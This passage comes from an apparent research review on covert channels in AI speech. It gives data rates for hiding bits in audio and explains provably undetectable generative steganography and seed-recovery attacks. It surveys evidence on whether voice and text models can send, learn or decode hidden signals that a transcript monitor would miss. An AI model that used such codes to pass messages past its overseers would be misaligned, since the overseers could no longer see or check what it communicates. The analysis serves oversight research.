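Yang and colleagues' method, Asymmetric Phase Coding (APC), carries much more. It writes a digital signature into the audio so that anyone with the signer's public key can check who signed it. APC puts one copy in the phase of selected frequencies and further copies in the differences in strength between neighbouring frequencies, which it adjusts to an even or odd number of steps. With error correction, the signed message takes 1,160 bits, or 116 bits a second in a ten-second clip. The shortest clip that can hold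 it lasts 4.09 seconds, which raises the rate to about 284 bits a second.

To measure how the extra capacity affects the audio, the researchers varied the payload of an earlier version from 16 to 1,160 bits on 30 clips. The PESQ score fell from 4.20 to 3.52. The signal-to-noise ratio, which here compares the speech with the changes made to it, fell from 26.4 to 15.6 decibels. This means that as the payload grew 72.5-fold, the energy of the changes grew about 12-fold, from about 1/440 of the speech's energy to 1/36.

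The exact scores are out of date, because the earlier version altered eight frames of audio where one was enough. The current version carries the full payload with a PESQ score of 3.82 on the larger set of 1,905 clips. PESQ also only estimates how human listeners would rate the audio. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the International Telecommunication Union withdrew it in January 2024 in favour of a newer standard, though researchers still use it for comparison with older work.

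In a separate test with a fixed payload, halving the step size in the strength channel made the mark weaker and raised the PESQ score from 3.82 to 4.11. It also lowered the share of clips with a readable signature after OGG Vorbis compression from 98.3% to 95.1%. A sender can therefore trade sound quality against reliability without changing the amount of data.

Mazurczyk describes a general trade-off among capacity, resistance to detection and robustness. A sender can protect a message by repeating it, which lowers the rate, or by making each change to the audio stronger, which makes it easier to hear and detect. High-capacity methods are usually less robust. When Yan and colleagues applied MP3 compression to audio from four older schemes, the receiver recovered about 50% of the bits correctly, which is no better than guessing. With a version of their own method trained to withstand such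 processing, the receiver recovered 89.7% correctly at a common MP3 setting, but each clip took 13,000 rounds of adjustments instead of 2,000.

APC was not designed to be secret, and anyone with the public key can find the frequencies it changes. A sender who had to avoid an audio detector would probably need to accept a lower data rate. If only the transcript is monitored, the rate is limited only by what the receiver can decode and what listeners will tolerate.

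Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take more than eight minutes of speech at half a bit a second, but about two seconds at APC's 116 bits a second. A one-gigabyte file would need nearly six days of continuous audio even at 16,000 bits a second, so speech is much better suited to leaking passwords, instructions or decisions than a large model's weights.

The table puts the main channels in order of rate. The rates come from different tests, and the first and fourth rows are calculations.

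| Channel | Hidden bits per second | Audibility | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause lengths | 0.5 with two lengths, 1 with four | Audible, but easy to take for ordinary pauses | Calculated for 150 words a minute, a pause every five words and no errors |
| Speech and silence sent to Siri | About 0.5 | Long silences, though nobody needs to hear the audio | Eavesdropper reads packet sizes; rate worked out from the time to send a card number |
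| AudioSeal watermark | 1.6 | PESQ 4.45 | One 16-bit message in a ten-second clip |
| Odd or even syllable lengths | Just under 4 | Half the syllables change by one unit | Calculated from one bit per syllable, before error correction |
| Phase coding, older method | 12.5 | Almost no loss of quality | Internet telephone speech |
| Echo or spread spectrum | About 20 | Good voice quality | Internet telephone speech |
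| WavMark watermark | Up to 32 | PESQ 4.12 | Mark designed to survive ordinary processing |
| APC signature | 116 | PESQ 3.82 | 1,160 bits in a ten-second clip, including error correction |
| Delayed packets | 84 to 2,872 | Estimated quality falls from 4.02 to 3.34 | G.711 on a local network; data absent from the decoded audio |
| Codec parameters | 100 to 2,000 | Slight loss at 100 | Telephone codecs; sender controls the compression |
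| Least significant bits | 800 to 8,000 | Loss of 0.3 points at 800 and 1 point at 2,600 in one system | Internet calls; sender can edit the samples |
| Optimised waveform changes | 1,600 to 16,000 | Probably inaudible | One-second clips; receiver has the original audio |

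## Can a speech generator hide a message without changing its output statistics?

A speech generator can avoid the usual trade-off between how much information is hidden and how easily it can be detected, because the generator already selects at random among many ways to speak the same sentence. Someone who controls that selection can use a hidden message to determine it. The model might have produced the resulting speech anyway, and in the best case no test of the audio can distinguish it from the model's ordinary output.

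### Cachin's measure

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed judging a hiding scheme by comparing two probability distributions. $P_c$ gives the probability of each possible cover, and $P_s$ gives the probability of each possible stego signal. The relative entropy between them is

$$D(P_c \,\|\, P_s) = \sum_x P_c(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_c(x)}{P_s(x)},$$

where the sum runs over every possible signal $x$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In effect, it measures how much evidence a clean recording gives, on average, that it is clean.

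Take the voice that normally makes 80% of its pauses short, and suppose a sender makes short and long pauses equally often. Each pause then contributes

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

If the pauses are independent, these contributions add up. Ten pauses give 2.8 bits, which typically shifts the odds by a factor of about seven, and the thirty pauses in a minute of speech shift them by a factor of more than 300.

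A detector is a rule that takes a recording and either flags it or passes it. If audio with a hidden message (stego) follows the same distribution as audio without one (cover), a rule that flags 5% of clean recordings will also flag 5% of those with a message. The average of its false alarm and miss rates is then 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Neither a better detector nor a longer recording lowers this error.

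Most recent schemes aim for a slightly weaker standard. Pang and Bai (2025), in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, give it alongside Cachin's. (They write his divergence with the two distributions in reverse order, but both versions are zero under the same condition.) The weaker standard allows a difference between the distributions as long as no efficient program $A$ can exploit it:

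$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{stego}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{cover}) = 1]\right| < \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

An output of 1 means the program flags the signal, and $\lambda$ is a security parameter, in practice tied to the length of the key. The right-hand side must shrink faster than any fixed power of $1/\lambda$. Schemes need this allowance because they compute their random numbers from a short key, and a warden with unlimited computing power could try every key.

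In both definitions, the cover is the model's own ordinary output, so the speech may still be obviously synthetic. Christian Schroeder de Witt, who helped develop a 2023 scheme with perfect security in Cachin's sense, said in Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes* that observers might notice AI-generated content but couldn't tell whether it held a secret. People already expect a voice agent's speech to come from an AI, so the cover isn't suspicious.

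### How a message replaces the random numbers

An ordinary sampler can divide the range from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, each as long as the probability the model gives that output. It then draws a random number and chooses the output whose segment contains it. A well-encrypted message looks like random bits, so a sender can turn it into a number between 0 and 1 and use that in place of the random number.

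Chen, Zhou and colleagues give a small example in *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models*. Their method runs arithmetic coding, a compression technique, in reverse. They put a binary point in front of the encrypted message, 010, to get 0.010, which is 0.25 in decimal. The generator has three possible symbols, 0, 1 and 2, and their probabilities change at each step.

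| Step | Probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 | Segments | Segment containing 0.25 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0–0.4, 0.4–0.5, 0.5–1 | 0–0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0–0.1, 0.1–0.2, 0.2–0.4 | 0.2–0.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.2–0.3, 0.3–0.35, 0.35–0.4 | 0.2–0.3 | 0 |

Each step divides the segment chosen in the previous step. The sender transmits the symbols 020. A receiver with the same model computes the same probabilities, follows the symbols to the segment from 0.2 to 0.3, and looks for a three-bit fraction inside it. Only 0.25 fits, so the message is 010. Two symbols would not be enough, because the segment from 0.2 to 0.4 also contains 0.375, the fraction for 011.

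This example doesn't preserve the probabilities exactly. The model would produce 020 with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. But one of the eight possible three-bit messages leads to 020, so with hidden messages it appears 12.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that the relative entropy is below $2/n$ for a sequence of $n$ symbols, so it approaches zero as the audio gets longer. But this is an average per symbol, so it still allows a total of up to two bits across the whole recording, all of which a detector can examine. A sender can reduce the distortion by adding random bits after the message, which spaces the possible starting numbers more finely.

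Pang and Bai note that an earlier arithmetic-coding scheme for text reused the same randomness from step to step, which can leak information about the message. Meteor, a 2021 scheme, avoids this by re-encrypting the remaining bits at each step.

The security proofs for newer schemes work by contradiction. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) starts with the real encoder, which computes its random numbers from a key, and replaces those numbers with truly random ones. If an efficient detector could notice the replacement, it could also distinguish the computed numbers from truly random ones, which a secure random number generator makes infeasible. The argument ends with an encoder that samples from the model and has no message. The guarantee therefore depends on how secure the random number generator is.

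### Testing the idea on synthetic speech

Chen and colleagues tried the method on WaveNet, a model that generates a waveform one sample at a time. They converted 1,000 short sentences into uncompressed speech clips, each half a second to three seconds long, at 16,000 samples a second. They hid 0.1 to 0.5 bits per sample, or 1,600 to 8,000 bits a second.

For comparison, the researchers hid data in the synthetic speech by two conventional methods. Least-significant-bit matching raises or lowers a sample by one step whenever its last bit doesn't match the next message bit. The other method is designed to place changes where they are hardest to detect. They then trained a separate detector for each combination of method and payload, using statistical features of the waveform and its frequencies.

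The detectors were wrong less than half the time on both conventional methods, and their error rate fell as the payload grew. On the generative scheme, they were wrong about half the time at every payload size. The researchers also compared how often different sample values occurred. By one measure, the energy distance, the difference between a clip with a hidden message and a clean clip of the same text was 0.0291, compared with 0.0337 between two clean clips made with different random numbers.

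One detector's 50% error rate doesn't rule out a better detector. But the same approach detected messages hidden by the conventional methods in similar audio at better than chance, so it can work in at least some cases, and the proof gives a reason to expect other detectors to fail too.

The researchers got a similar result with WaveGlow, which turns a whole block of random noise into speech and can run in reverse to recover the noise. They put the encrypted message into the noise. They give the capacity as up to 32 or 64 bits per sample, depending on the computer's number format. This is a theoretical ceiling, and it is more than an ordinary 16-bit recording could hold. Encoding time also doubles with each extra bit.

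### Capacity in audio and text

SparSamp, a 2025 method that Pang and Bai describe as the latest advance in provable security, gets close to the maximum capacity. It builds on Discop, which uses shifted copies of a random number. Suppose the key produces 0.3. The sender samples with 0.3 to send a 0, and with 0.8, which is 0.5 higher, to send a 1. If the first 60% of the range belongs to output A and the rest to output B, the receiver sees A for a 0 and B for a 1. Both numbers are equally random to anyone without the key, so A still appears 60% of the time.

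If both numbers fall in the same segment, that output reveals nothing about the bit. SparSamp works with longer blocks of message bits and keeps track of which blocks are still possible after each output. It then spaces the remaining candidates further apart, so later outputs are more likely to separate them.

With WaveRNN, another model that generates audio one sample at a time, SparSamp hid 4.83 bits per sample. This was 96.5% of the roughly five bits of entropy available, where entropy measures the average uncertainty in the model's choice of each sample. With the language model Llama-3, SparSamp hid 2.66 bits per text token. The audio figure is less than twice the text figure, but a voice model makes far more choices per second than a language model.

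The number of hidden bits per second of audio depends on the version of WaveRNN. PyTorch's *TACOTRON2_WAVERNN_PHONE_LJSPEECH*, a public text-to-speech system, includes a version with 8-bit samples. Its frequency range reaches 11,025 hertz, and a recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so it probably uses 22,050 samples a second. At that rate, 4.83 bits per sample is about 106,500 bits a second, or 60% of all the bits in an 8-bit recording. At 16,000 samples a second, it would be about 77,000 bits a second. The original WaveRNN in *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis* (2018) makes two 8-bit choices for each 16-bit sample, so the rate would double if SparSamp's 4.83 bits refers to one of those choices.

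Speech at 150 words a minute uses about 3.3 text tokens a second, assuming four tokens for every three words. At that rate, Llama-3 could hide about nine bits a second in the words of its reply, roughly 1/12,000 of what WaveRNN could hide in the sound. Pang and Bai put the entropy of a Mistral model at 0.91 to 1.05 bits per token, which would limit it to only about three bits a second.

| What the sampler chooses | Hidden bits per choice | Choices per second | Hidden bits per second of speech |
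|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 text tokens, with SparSamp | 2.66 | About 3.3 | About 9 |
| Moshi audio tokens, theoretical ceiling | 11 | 100 | 1,100 |
| WaveNet samples, largest payload tested | 0.5 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| WaveRNN samples, with SparSamp | 4.83 | 22,050 | About 106,500 |

The Moshi row is a better guide to current speech models than the WaveRNN row, because modern systems usually sample codec tokens and so make far fewer random choices. Its 1,100 bits a second is an upper limit that would require every token to be equally likely at every step. Real models are much more predictable, so the true capacity of a codec-based voice is probably some hundreds of bits a second, which is still far more than its words can carry.

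The SparSamp paper also reports a rate of 9,223 bits a second for WaveRNN, but this is computing speed, the number of bits the program embeds in each second it runs. At 4.83 bits per sample, that is about 1,900 samples a second, so one second of speech would take more than 11 seconds to generate. A one-gigabyte file would fit into about 21 hours of audio, but generating that audio at the reported speed would take ten days.

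### What the sender and receiver need

According to *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), provably undetectable schemes usually require both parties to share a key and run the same model on the same input. The sender must also replace the model's normal sampler, and the receiver needs the output almost exactly as the model produced it. In the WaveNet scheme, one altered sample can lead the receiver into the wrong segment, and the error can carry forward because every later probability depends on the samples before it.

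The generator's input can be easier to share when the message is hidden in speech than when it is hidden in text. In Chen and colleagues' system, the receiver transcribes the stego audio with a speech recogniser and feeds the words into the same text-to-speech system to reconstruct the probabilities, so the sender never has to transmit the text separately. But one wrongly transcribed word could corrupt the message.

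Researchers have since loosened several of these conditions, usually with some drawback. Bai and colleagues designed a scheme in which the receiver needs only the key, not the model or its input. Suppose the generator is choosing between two symbols, *a* and *b*. To send a 0, the sender puts *a* at the start of the range and *b* at the end. To send a 1, the sender reverses them. A low random number tends to select *a* in the first arrangement and *b* in the second. The receiver can compute the random numbers from the key and check which arrangement fits the received symbols better. One symbol is weak evidence, so the receiver combines many to read each bit. The receiver can still read the message if somebody replaces a small share of the symbols.

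Pang and Bai removed the need to see the model's probabilities. In their method, the sender asks a hosted model for several candidate tokens, using a different random seed for each, and assigns each candidate to a possible piece of the message. The sender then outputs the candidate that matches the real message. The receiver repeats the requests to see which pieces could have led to that token. The method works with any service that accepts a seed and returns tokens, so a customer could use it without access to the server. They tested it on text, and it would be much harder to use with a speech service that returned only finished audio.

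Exact delivery may also be less of an obstacle than it was. *PRoADS* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model, which refines random noise into audio step by step, and hid the message in the starting noise. The receiver ran the process backwards to estimate that noise. The decoder makes this difficult, because re-encoding the finished audio doesn't exactly recover what went into the decoder, so the receiver adjusts its estimate repeatedly until it closely reproduces the audio.

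Each ten-second clip held 57,344 hidden bits, or about 5,700 a second. The receiver misread 0.09% of them from the original audio and 0.15%, or 86 bits per clip, after MP3 compression at 64 kilobits a second. Error correction could repair that many errors. Generating a clip took 6.8 seconds, and extracting the message took 106 seconds. However, the audio consisted of general sounds, and the researchers didn't test a detector.

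They rely instead on an earlier argument that the message-bearing noise has the same distribution as ordinary noise. This argument may have a gap. The method rotates the message with a matrix that preserves total energy. If the bits enter as plus one and minus one, the message-bearing part of the noise has the same energy in every clip, while the energy of ordinary noise varies a little. A warden who could run the model backwards might look for this constant energy.

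All of these methods require control of the random choices, so the results apply much more to a compromised deployment than to a model acting alone. Cryptographers study a close parallel called an algorithm-substitution attack, in which someone replaces a program with a version that leaks secrets through normal-looking output. Berndt and Liskiewicz proved in 2017 that a successful attack of this kind is formally equivalent to a secure hiding scheme.

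This distinction is less clear for an AI agent that can run code. If the agent can install a text-to-speech program or change the one it uses, it can control the sampler as an operator would, and the same mathematics applies. Whether it can do this depends on its access to software, which an overseer can check and restrict.

For a code learned in the weights, the result of Cachin's measure depends on what counts as a cover. If an overseer compares a suspect model's speech with more speech from the same model, the relative entropy is zero even if every recording contains the code. The overseer has to compare it with a trusted reference, such as speech from an earlier version of the model, but ordinary differences in training would then also raise the relative entropy. Even for a compromised deployment, zero relative entropy protects only the signal, and the receiver's later behaviour may still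 reveal that a message arrived.

### When the random numbers are guessable

The proofs assume that nobody can guess the key or the random numbers that come from it. Real software sometimes falls well short of this. Many programs generate all their random numbers from a single starting value, called a seed, and a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) showed that one graphics processor can search them all in seconds.

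The researchers worked with text generated in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Each token in a text occupied a known segment of the range from 0 to 1, so the random number at that step must have fallen in that segment. The search computes the numbers that each seed would produce and discards any seed whose numbers fall outside a segment. A token with a probability of one half eliminates about half of the wrong seeds, and a few hundred tokens usually leave only one seed.

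The researchers generated 125 texts with each of six models. When they knew the prompt, they recovered the right seed for 84.5% of the texts. Each successful recovery took 34 seconds on average. The recovery rate was highest for English news, at 97.3%, and lowest for computer code, at 56.7%, because code is so predictable that many tokens rule out hardly any seeds.

They could often recover the seed without the prompt too. They substituted an empty prompt, which gave only approximate segments, and looked for the seed with the most matches. With 600 to 800 tokens, this method was nearly perfect for most kinds of text and took about 12 seconds. Recovery depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's choices are. In a separate test, it failed completely at a temperature of 0.1 and worked best at 1.1.

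The same weakness can help a sender hide a message. Someone who can set the seed can use a 32-bit encrypted message as the seed and leave the sampler unchanged. The text still comes from the model's normal sampling process, and a receiver who runs the search recovers the message. Thirty-two bits would hold two four-digit codes. Finding the seed doesn't by itself expose the sender, because ordinary text also has a seed and an encrypted message looks like any other random number.

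A searchable seed is much more damaging to schemes such as Discop and SparSamp, which use a shared seed as their secret key. A warden with the model could try each key and check whether the output fits the scheme's rules. Mächtle and colleagues didn't break either scheme directly, but they conclude that keeping the prompt secret probably won't protect the seed. The sender can defend against this search by using a longer key. At the speed of Mächtle and colleagues' 12-second search, one processor would need about 1,600 years to try every 64-bit seed, and trying every 128-bit key would be infeasible.

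A weak random number generator on the provider's side can expose even a sender with a strong key. If a service normally uses 32-bit seeds, it can produce at most 4.3 billion different outputs for a given input, a tiny fraction of what the model's probabilities allow. A reply sampled with an encrypted message would almost certainly match none of them. An auditor who had the exact input, model and settings could try every seed, find no match and conclude that something had interfered with the sampling. In Cachin's terms, the cover distribution is the distribution of outputs the software actually produces, but the sender has matched the model's probabilities instead.

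Nobody appears to have tried this search on speech. Mächtle and some of the same colleagues earlier recovered seeds from AI-generated images, which suggests the weakness isn't limited to text. Audio has many more random choices to test, but an auditor with only the finished sound would first have to recover the tokens or noise used to generate it.

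## Do today's speech models send or read hidden signals?

No published study appears to show a current speech model hiding information in its voice unless somebody built, trained or told it to. Hardly anyone has looked, so the lack of findings is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Research on hiding information in audio mostly tests methods designed for that purpose, and research on how voice models handle prosody mostly concerns ordinary meanings such as fear or sarcasm. Researchers have tested some of the abilities a model would need: recognising differences in a voice, acting on them, and controlling its own voice well enough to produce them.

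### The closest cases

The closest thing to an acoustic code that a model developed without being taught comes from an old voice converter. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Unpaired Voice Transformation on Impaired Speech* (Chen, Lee and Tsao, 2018) compares methods for making a patient with a serious mouth injury easier to understand. One method was CycleGAN, which trains two networks together. The first turned the patient's speech into normal-sounding speech, and the second turned it back. Training rewarded the pair when the reconstruction matched the original.

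The converted speech looked quite different from the original on a spectrogram, a picture of a sound's energy at each frequency over time. Yet the second network rebuilt the original almost exactly, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the first network had hidden the details the second needed. Chu and Zhmoginov had already found this behaviour in images (*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, 2017), where the network hid the details as a faint, high-frequency pattern.

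In both cases, nobody asked for a hidden channel, but the training goal made one useful, and the sender and receiver learned together. Speech models don't usually train with a receiver that has to recover information from their audio. The audio evidence is also limited to spectrograms of one example. The networks worked on spectrograms, so it is unclear whether the hidden details would survive in a recording.

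Training can also shape a model's speech to suit another model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, describe a text-to-speech model that was rewarded when a second model recognised the intended emotion in its speech. It began to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the reward. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated its naturalness at 3.61 out of five, compared with 3.72 for a version trained only on recorded examples, though the margins of error overlap. The clicks were audible and carried no hidden message, but the model had learned to make sounds that influenced another model for reasons unrelated to what people hear in them, and a learned code would need such sounds.

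Agents do develop a protocol when researchers reward communication directly. In *Towards Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication*, Eloff, Räsänen and colleagues (2021) trained one agent to describe a set of attributes to another over a noisy acoustic channel. The speaker learned to add redundancy, which helped the listener cope with errors. These agents were trained only to communicate, so the experiment shows that agents can learn such a code, but not that a voice assistant would.

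GibberLink, a hackathon project that spread widely online, is a programmed switch from speech to audible data tones, though it can look like a secret AI language. According to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, the developers set up one agent to book a hotel room for a wedding and another to act as the hotel's booking system. They told both agents to switch to the sound protocol if they believed the other was also an AI. After the switch, the voice call ended and ggwave, an open-source library, sent the agents' messages as tones that sounded like a dial-up modem. Screens on both devices showed highlights of the exchange as text.

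Anyone with the same library could presumably decode the tones. But an overseer with only the voice call's transcript would miss the rest of the conversation, because that call had already ended.

### Recognising a cue without acting on it

To receive a signal from a voice, a model has to respond to something other than the words. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested this with four commercial systems: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni. In one scenario, each system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who cried while insisting that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs. In 19 of 20 runs, they also approved an $8,400 transfer authorised in a frightened voice, and they signed up a sarcastic volunteer every time.

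Three of the four systems could usually identify the distress, fear or sarcasm when asked about it directly. Telling the systems to consider the voice helped with the bank transfer but made little difference in the emergency call. Even when the researchers forbade them to rely on the words alone, the systems kept the line open for the crying caller in only one of 20 runs. The study used few recordings, all synthetic, so the rates are rough.

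Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, looked for where the information gets lost. They studied four models that take in audio and answer in text, using recordings with the same words but different intonation or emotion. First, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the intonation or emotion from the output of each model's audio encoder. Then they took the model's internal state just before it answered and applied the model's own final step for turning states into words. This technique, called a logit lens, can show, for example, whether the state already favours "question" over "statement".

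Finally, they compared the model's answers from a transcript, from the audio, and from a transcript with a written description of the delivery. They calculated how much of the possible improvement the audio provided as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{audio}} - R_{\text{text}}}{R_{\text{text+cue}} - R_{\text{text}}},$$

where $R$ is the share of examples of a category that the model labels correctly.

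In seven of 11 combinations of model and dataset, the correct category could be read from the model's internal states, but its answers used that information only partly or not at all. The most extreme case was DeSTA2.5-Audio, which answered "statement" for every recording unless the transcript described the intonation, even though a probe could perfectly separate its internal states for questions and statements. The other three models recovered 30% to 36% of the possible improvement on that task. In one model, the problem also arose earlier, because the audio encoder lost much of the emotional information before the language model received it.

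A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal states. They calculated the average difference $d$ between the states for two categories and added a multiple of it to the state $h$ before the model answered:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d.$$

In Qwen2.5-Omni, this edit raised the share of angry clips labelled angry from 36.6% to 100%. Strong edits can also make the model mislabel clips from the other category, so they bias the answer more than they improve the model's judgement. In a second test, Peng and Nuchged replaced the state with one from a matching recording in the opposite category. The answers shifted in the expected direction, so the information is held where it can influence the output. They didn't test models that answer in speech, so it is unclear whether those models have the same problem.

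*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using sentences recorded in seven styles, including whispering and laughing. Probes identified the style from the audio encoders with 82% to 85% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. When the researchers asked the models to describe the tone, Qwen2-Audio's answers matched the style 19.7% of the time, Chroma's 22.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni's 53.7%. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as "angry" in all seven styles.

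To measure whether the answers followed the words or the voice, the researchers calculated

$$L = \frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, e)},$$

where NMI is a normalised measure of how much one variable reveals about another, $\hat t$ is the tone the model names, $x$ is the text and $e$ is the speaking style. A value near 1 means that the answers mostly follow the words. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.977, Chroma 0.844 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.272. The measure favours words because there are many more sentences than styles, but the large difference between the Qwen models remained when the researchers corrected for this.

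They attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better result to its training to generate speech. That is plausible, because Qwen2-Audio has a similar design and produces only text. But Chroma also generates speech and did little better than Qwen2-Audio, so speech training probably isn't the whole explanation.

### VoxParity

In September 2026, Mangla ran VoxParity, the broadest test of whether voice agents act on sound, on 28 systems (*Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, 2026). It has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors. In nearly all of them, the caller's words stay the same while a change in the audio changes the correct action. In one, a customer agrees to have their electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background, so the agent should put the disconnection on hold.

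A high score alone doesn't show that a system used the sound, because some systems choose better actions from the words. Mangla therefore ran each system on the audio and on an exact transcript, where possible, and did the same with a cascade whose language model never received the audio. The gain from sound is

$$G = (A_{\text{system}} - T_{\text{system}}) - (A_{\text{cascade}} - T_{\text{cascade}}),$$

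where $A$ is the score from audio and $T$ the score from the transcript. The cascade's difference accounts for changes caused by transcription, such as a dropped word. A system passes if its gain is reliably above zero after a correction for the number of systems tested.

Eleven of the 23 systems that could also take a transcript passed. Among the seven production realtime agents in that group, only a version of Gemini 2.5 Live passed, and neither of the OpenAI systems did. The median score across all 28 systems was 0.34 on calls with an audible cue, the same as the cascade's score.

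When a scenario stated the rule linking the sound to the action, 18 of the 23 systems acted on the sound more than the cascade did, compared with only one when the rule was implied. These counts are exploratory, but an experiment also suggests that instructions matter. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of correct actions on emotional calls rose from 40% to 83% when it was given a written description of the caller's voice and the missing rule.

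A receiver in a covert exchange would normally know the code, which is much closer to being given a rule than to working without one. Poor results without a stated rule therefore offer little reassurance about a model whose operator has told it what to listen for. For a learned code, the results suggest that the necessary link between sound and action is currently often weak.

Even the leading systems often ignored quieter cues that they had recognised. The four highest-scoring systems whose recognition Mangla could measure followed the words instead of the cue 6% of the time after correctly identifying signs of acute alarm, such as panic or gasping. They did so 52% of the time after correctly identifying quieter states such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm.

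The recordings are a weakness of the benchmark. Most were synthetic, and no person rated 247 of the 309 scored versions. An AI judge approved those, although it agreed with people on only about a third of the 61 clips used to check it. Some systems may therefore have missed cues that were barely present.

All of these studies used cues meant for human listeners. They don't show whether a model can distinguish a 300-millisecond pause from a 400-millisecond one, or recognise a pattern in spectral detail that people can't hear. The receiver need not be a speech model, since ordinary software can measure pauses and pass on the result.

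### How well models control their own voices

A sender needs to change its voice in a way that the receiver can measure. *StyleBench* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested obvious changes by asking models to speak faster or slower, louder or softer, and at a higher or lower pitch. It started with ten open models but tested voice control only in the five that kept a conversation reasonably coherent. The table shows how often each model made a clear change in the requested direction after the first request.

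| Model | Speed | Volume | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 81.9% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 77.5% | 61.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.5% | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |

A rate near 50% may mean no control, because a voice that varied at random would often move in the requested direction by chance. Kimi-Audio's control of speed was the best result. If a faster reply meant 1 and a slower one meant 0, and every failure flipped the bit, the model could send about 0.32 bits per reply, so a four-digit code would take about 42 replies.

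Some commercial models have done better, at least with pitch. *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports that GPT-4o followed an instruction to speak in a high voice in 89% of first replies and 75.6% of fourth replies. Gemini Live's success with a low voice fell from 67% to 54% by the third reply. A sender relying on an instruction given at the start of a call would therefore make more errors as the call went on.

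There is less evidence about timing. *TiCo* (2026) introduced a benchmark to test whether spoken dialogue models can produce a reply of a requested length, because no existing benchmark measured this. Controlling the total length of a reply is also much easier than controlling individual pauses.

These tests openly request changes that a listener should notice. A covert sender could use smaller changes if the receiver measured them accurately, but it would have to make them without prompting while carrying on a normal conversation. Researchers could test this directly by giving a speech model a secret and a code for conveying it through pauses, asking the model to hold a conversation, and counting the bits that a receiver recovered from the audio. No published study appears to have done this.

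### What text models can do

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on text models. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models an ordinary task, such as writing travel advice, along with a secret message and a rule for encoding it. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are smaller than their makers' strongest models. They produced 7,200 texts across six encoding rules, and each model then tried to decode its own texts.

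Earlier studies usually measured only whether the decoder recovered the message, so a failure could have come from either the sender or the decoder. Tailor and colleagues also used a program to check whether the message was present in the text. In 168 texts, the message was recoverable but the decoder had missed it.

The program also found 706 texts with messages in patterns that the instructions hadn't specified, 675 of them from Gemini. One rule required each letter to be encoded as eight binary digits but didn't specify how to represent the digits in the text. In 158 texts, a word with an even number of letters stood for 0 and a word with an odd number stood for 1. For example, words with 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters give 01110011, the standard code for "s".

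The ability to decode varied even more. Gemini recovered 157 of those 158 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude recovered one. With instructions for extracting the hidden symbols, Claude recovered 57 messages from a separate set of 72 texts, up from five without them. But Gemini was probably filling in likely words from partial evidence instead of decoding every letter. When the researchers edited texts to change one letter of the hidden message, Gemini still returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the edited one in only four.

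Fine-tuning can teach a model a fixed code. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues trained models to leak secrets from their context by choosing words from different parts of their vocabulary. The models sent 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy on new prompts, and combining three outputs raised this above 97%, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The code is in the model's weights, so the sender doesn't need to control the sampler.

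A learned code may not leave an obvious statistical trace. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* describes a model with a few extra layers trained for minimum-entropy coupling, which matches messages to outputs so that the outputs keep their normal probabilities when averaged over random messages. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Despite Instructions*, that feedback on a shared task could be enough for text agents to develop a private signal without being given a code.

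These methods apply directly to the words a voice agent speaks. A code based on word lengths would carry one bit per word through a cascade, or 2.5 bits a second at 150 words a minute. A transcript would preserve the code, though the monitor might not notice it.

Findings about hidden signals in text transfer less easily to the sound of speech than to its words. A text receiver gets exactly the words the sender chose, while an audio receiver has to estimate codec tokens or pause lengths from a waveform. Text models can also choose words by familiar features such as length or first letter, but codec tokens have no such familiar descriptions, so a prompt that works in text may have no equivalent in audio. In some designs, the part of the model that has access to the secret doesn't choose the audio tokens.

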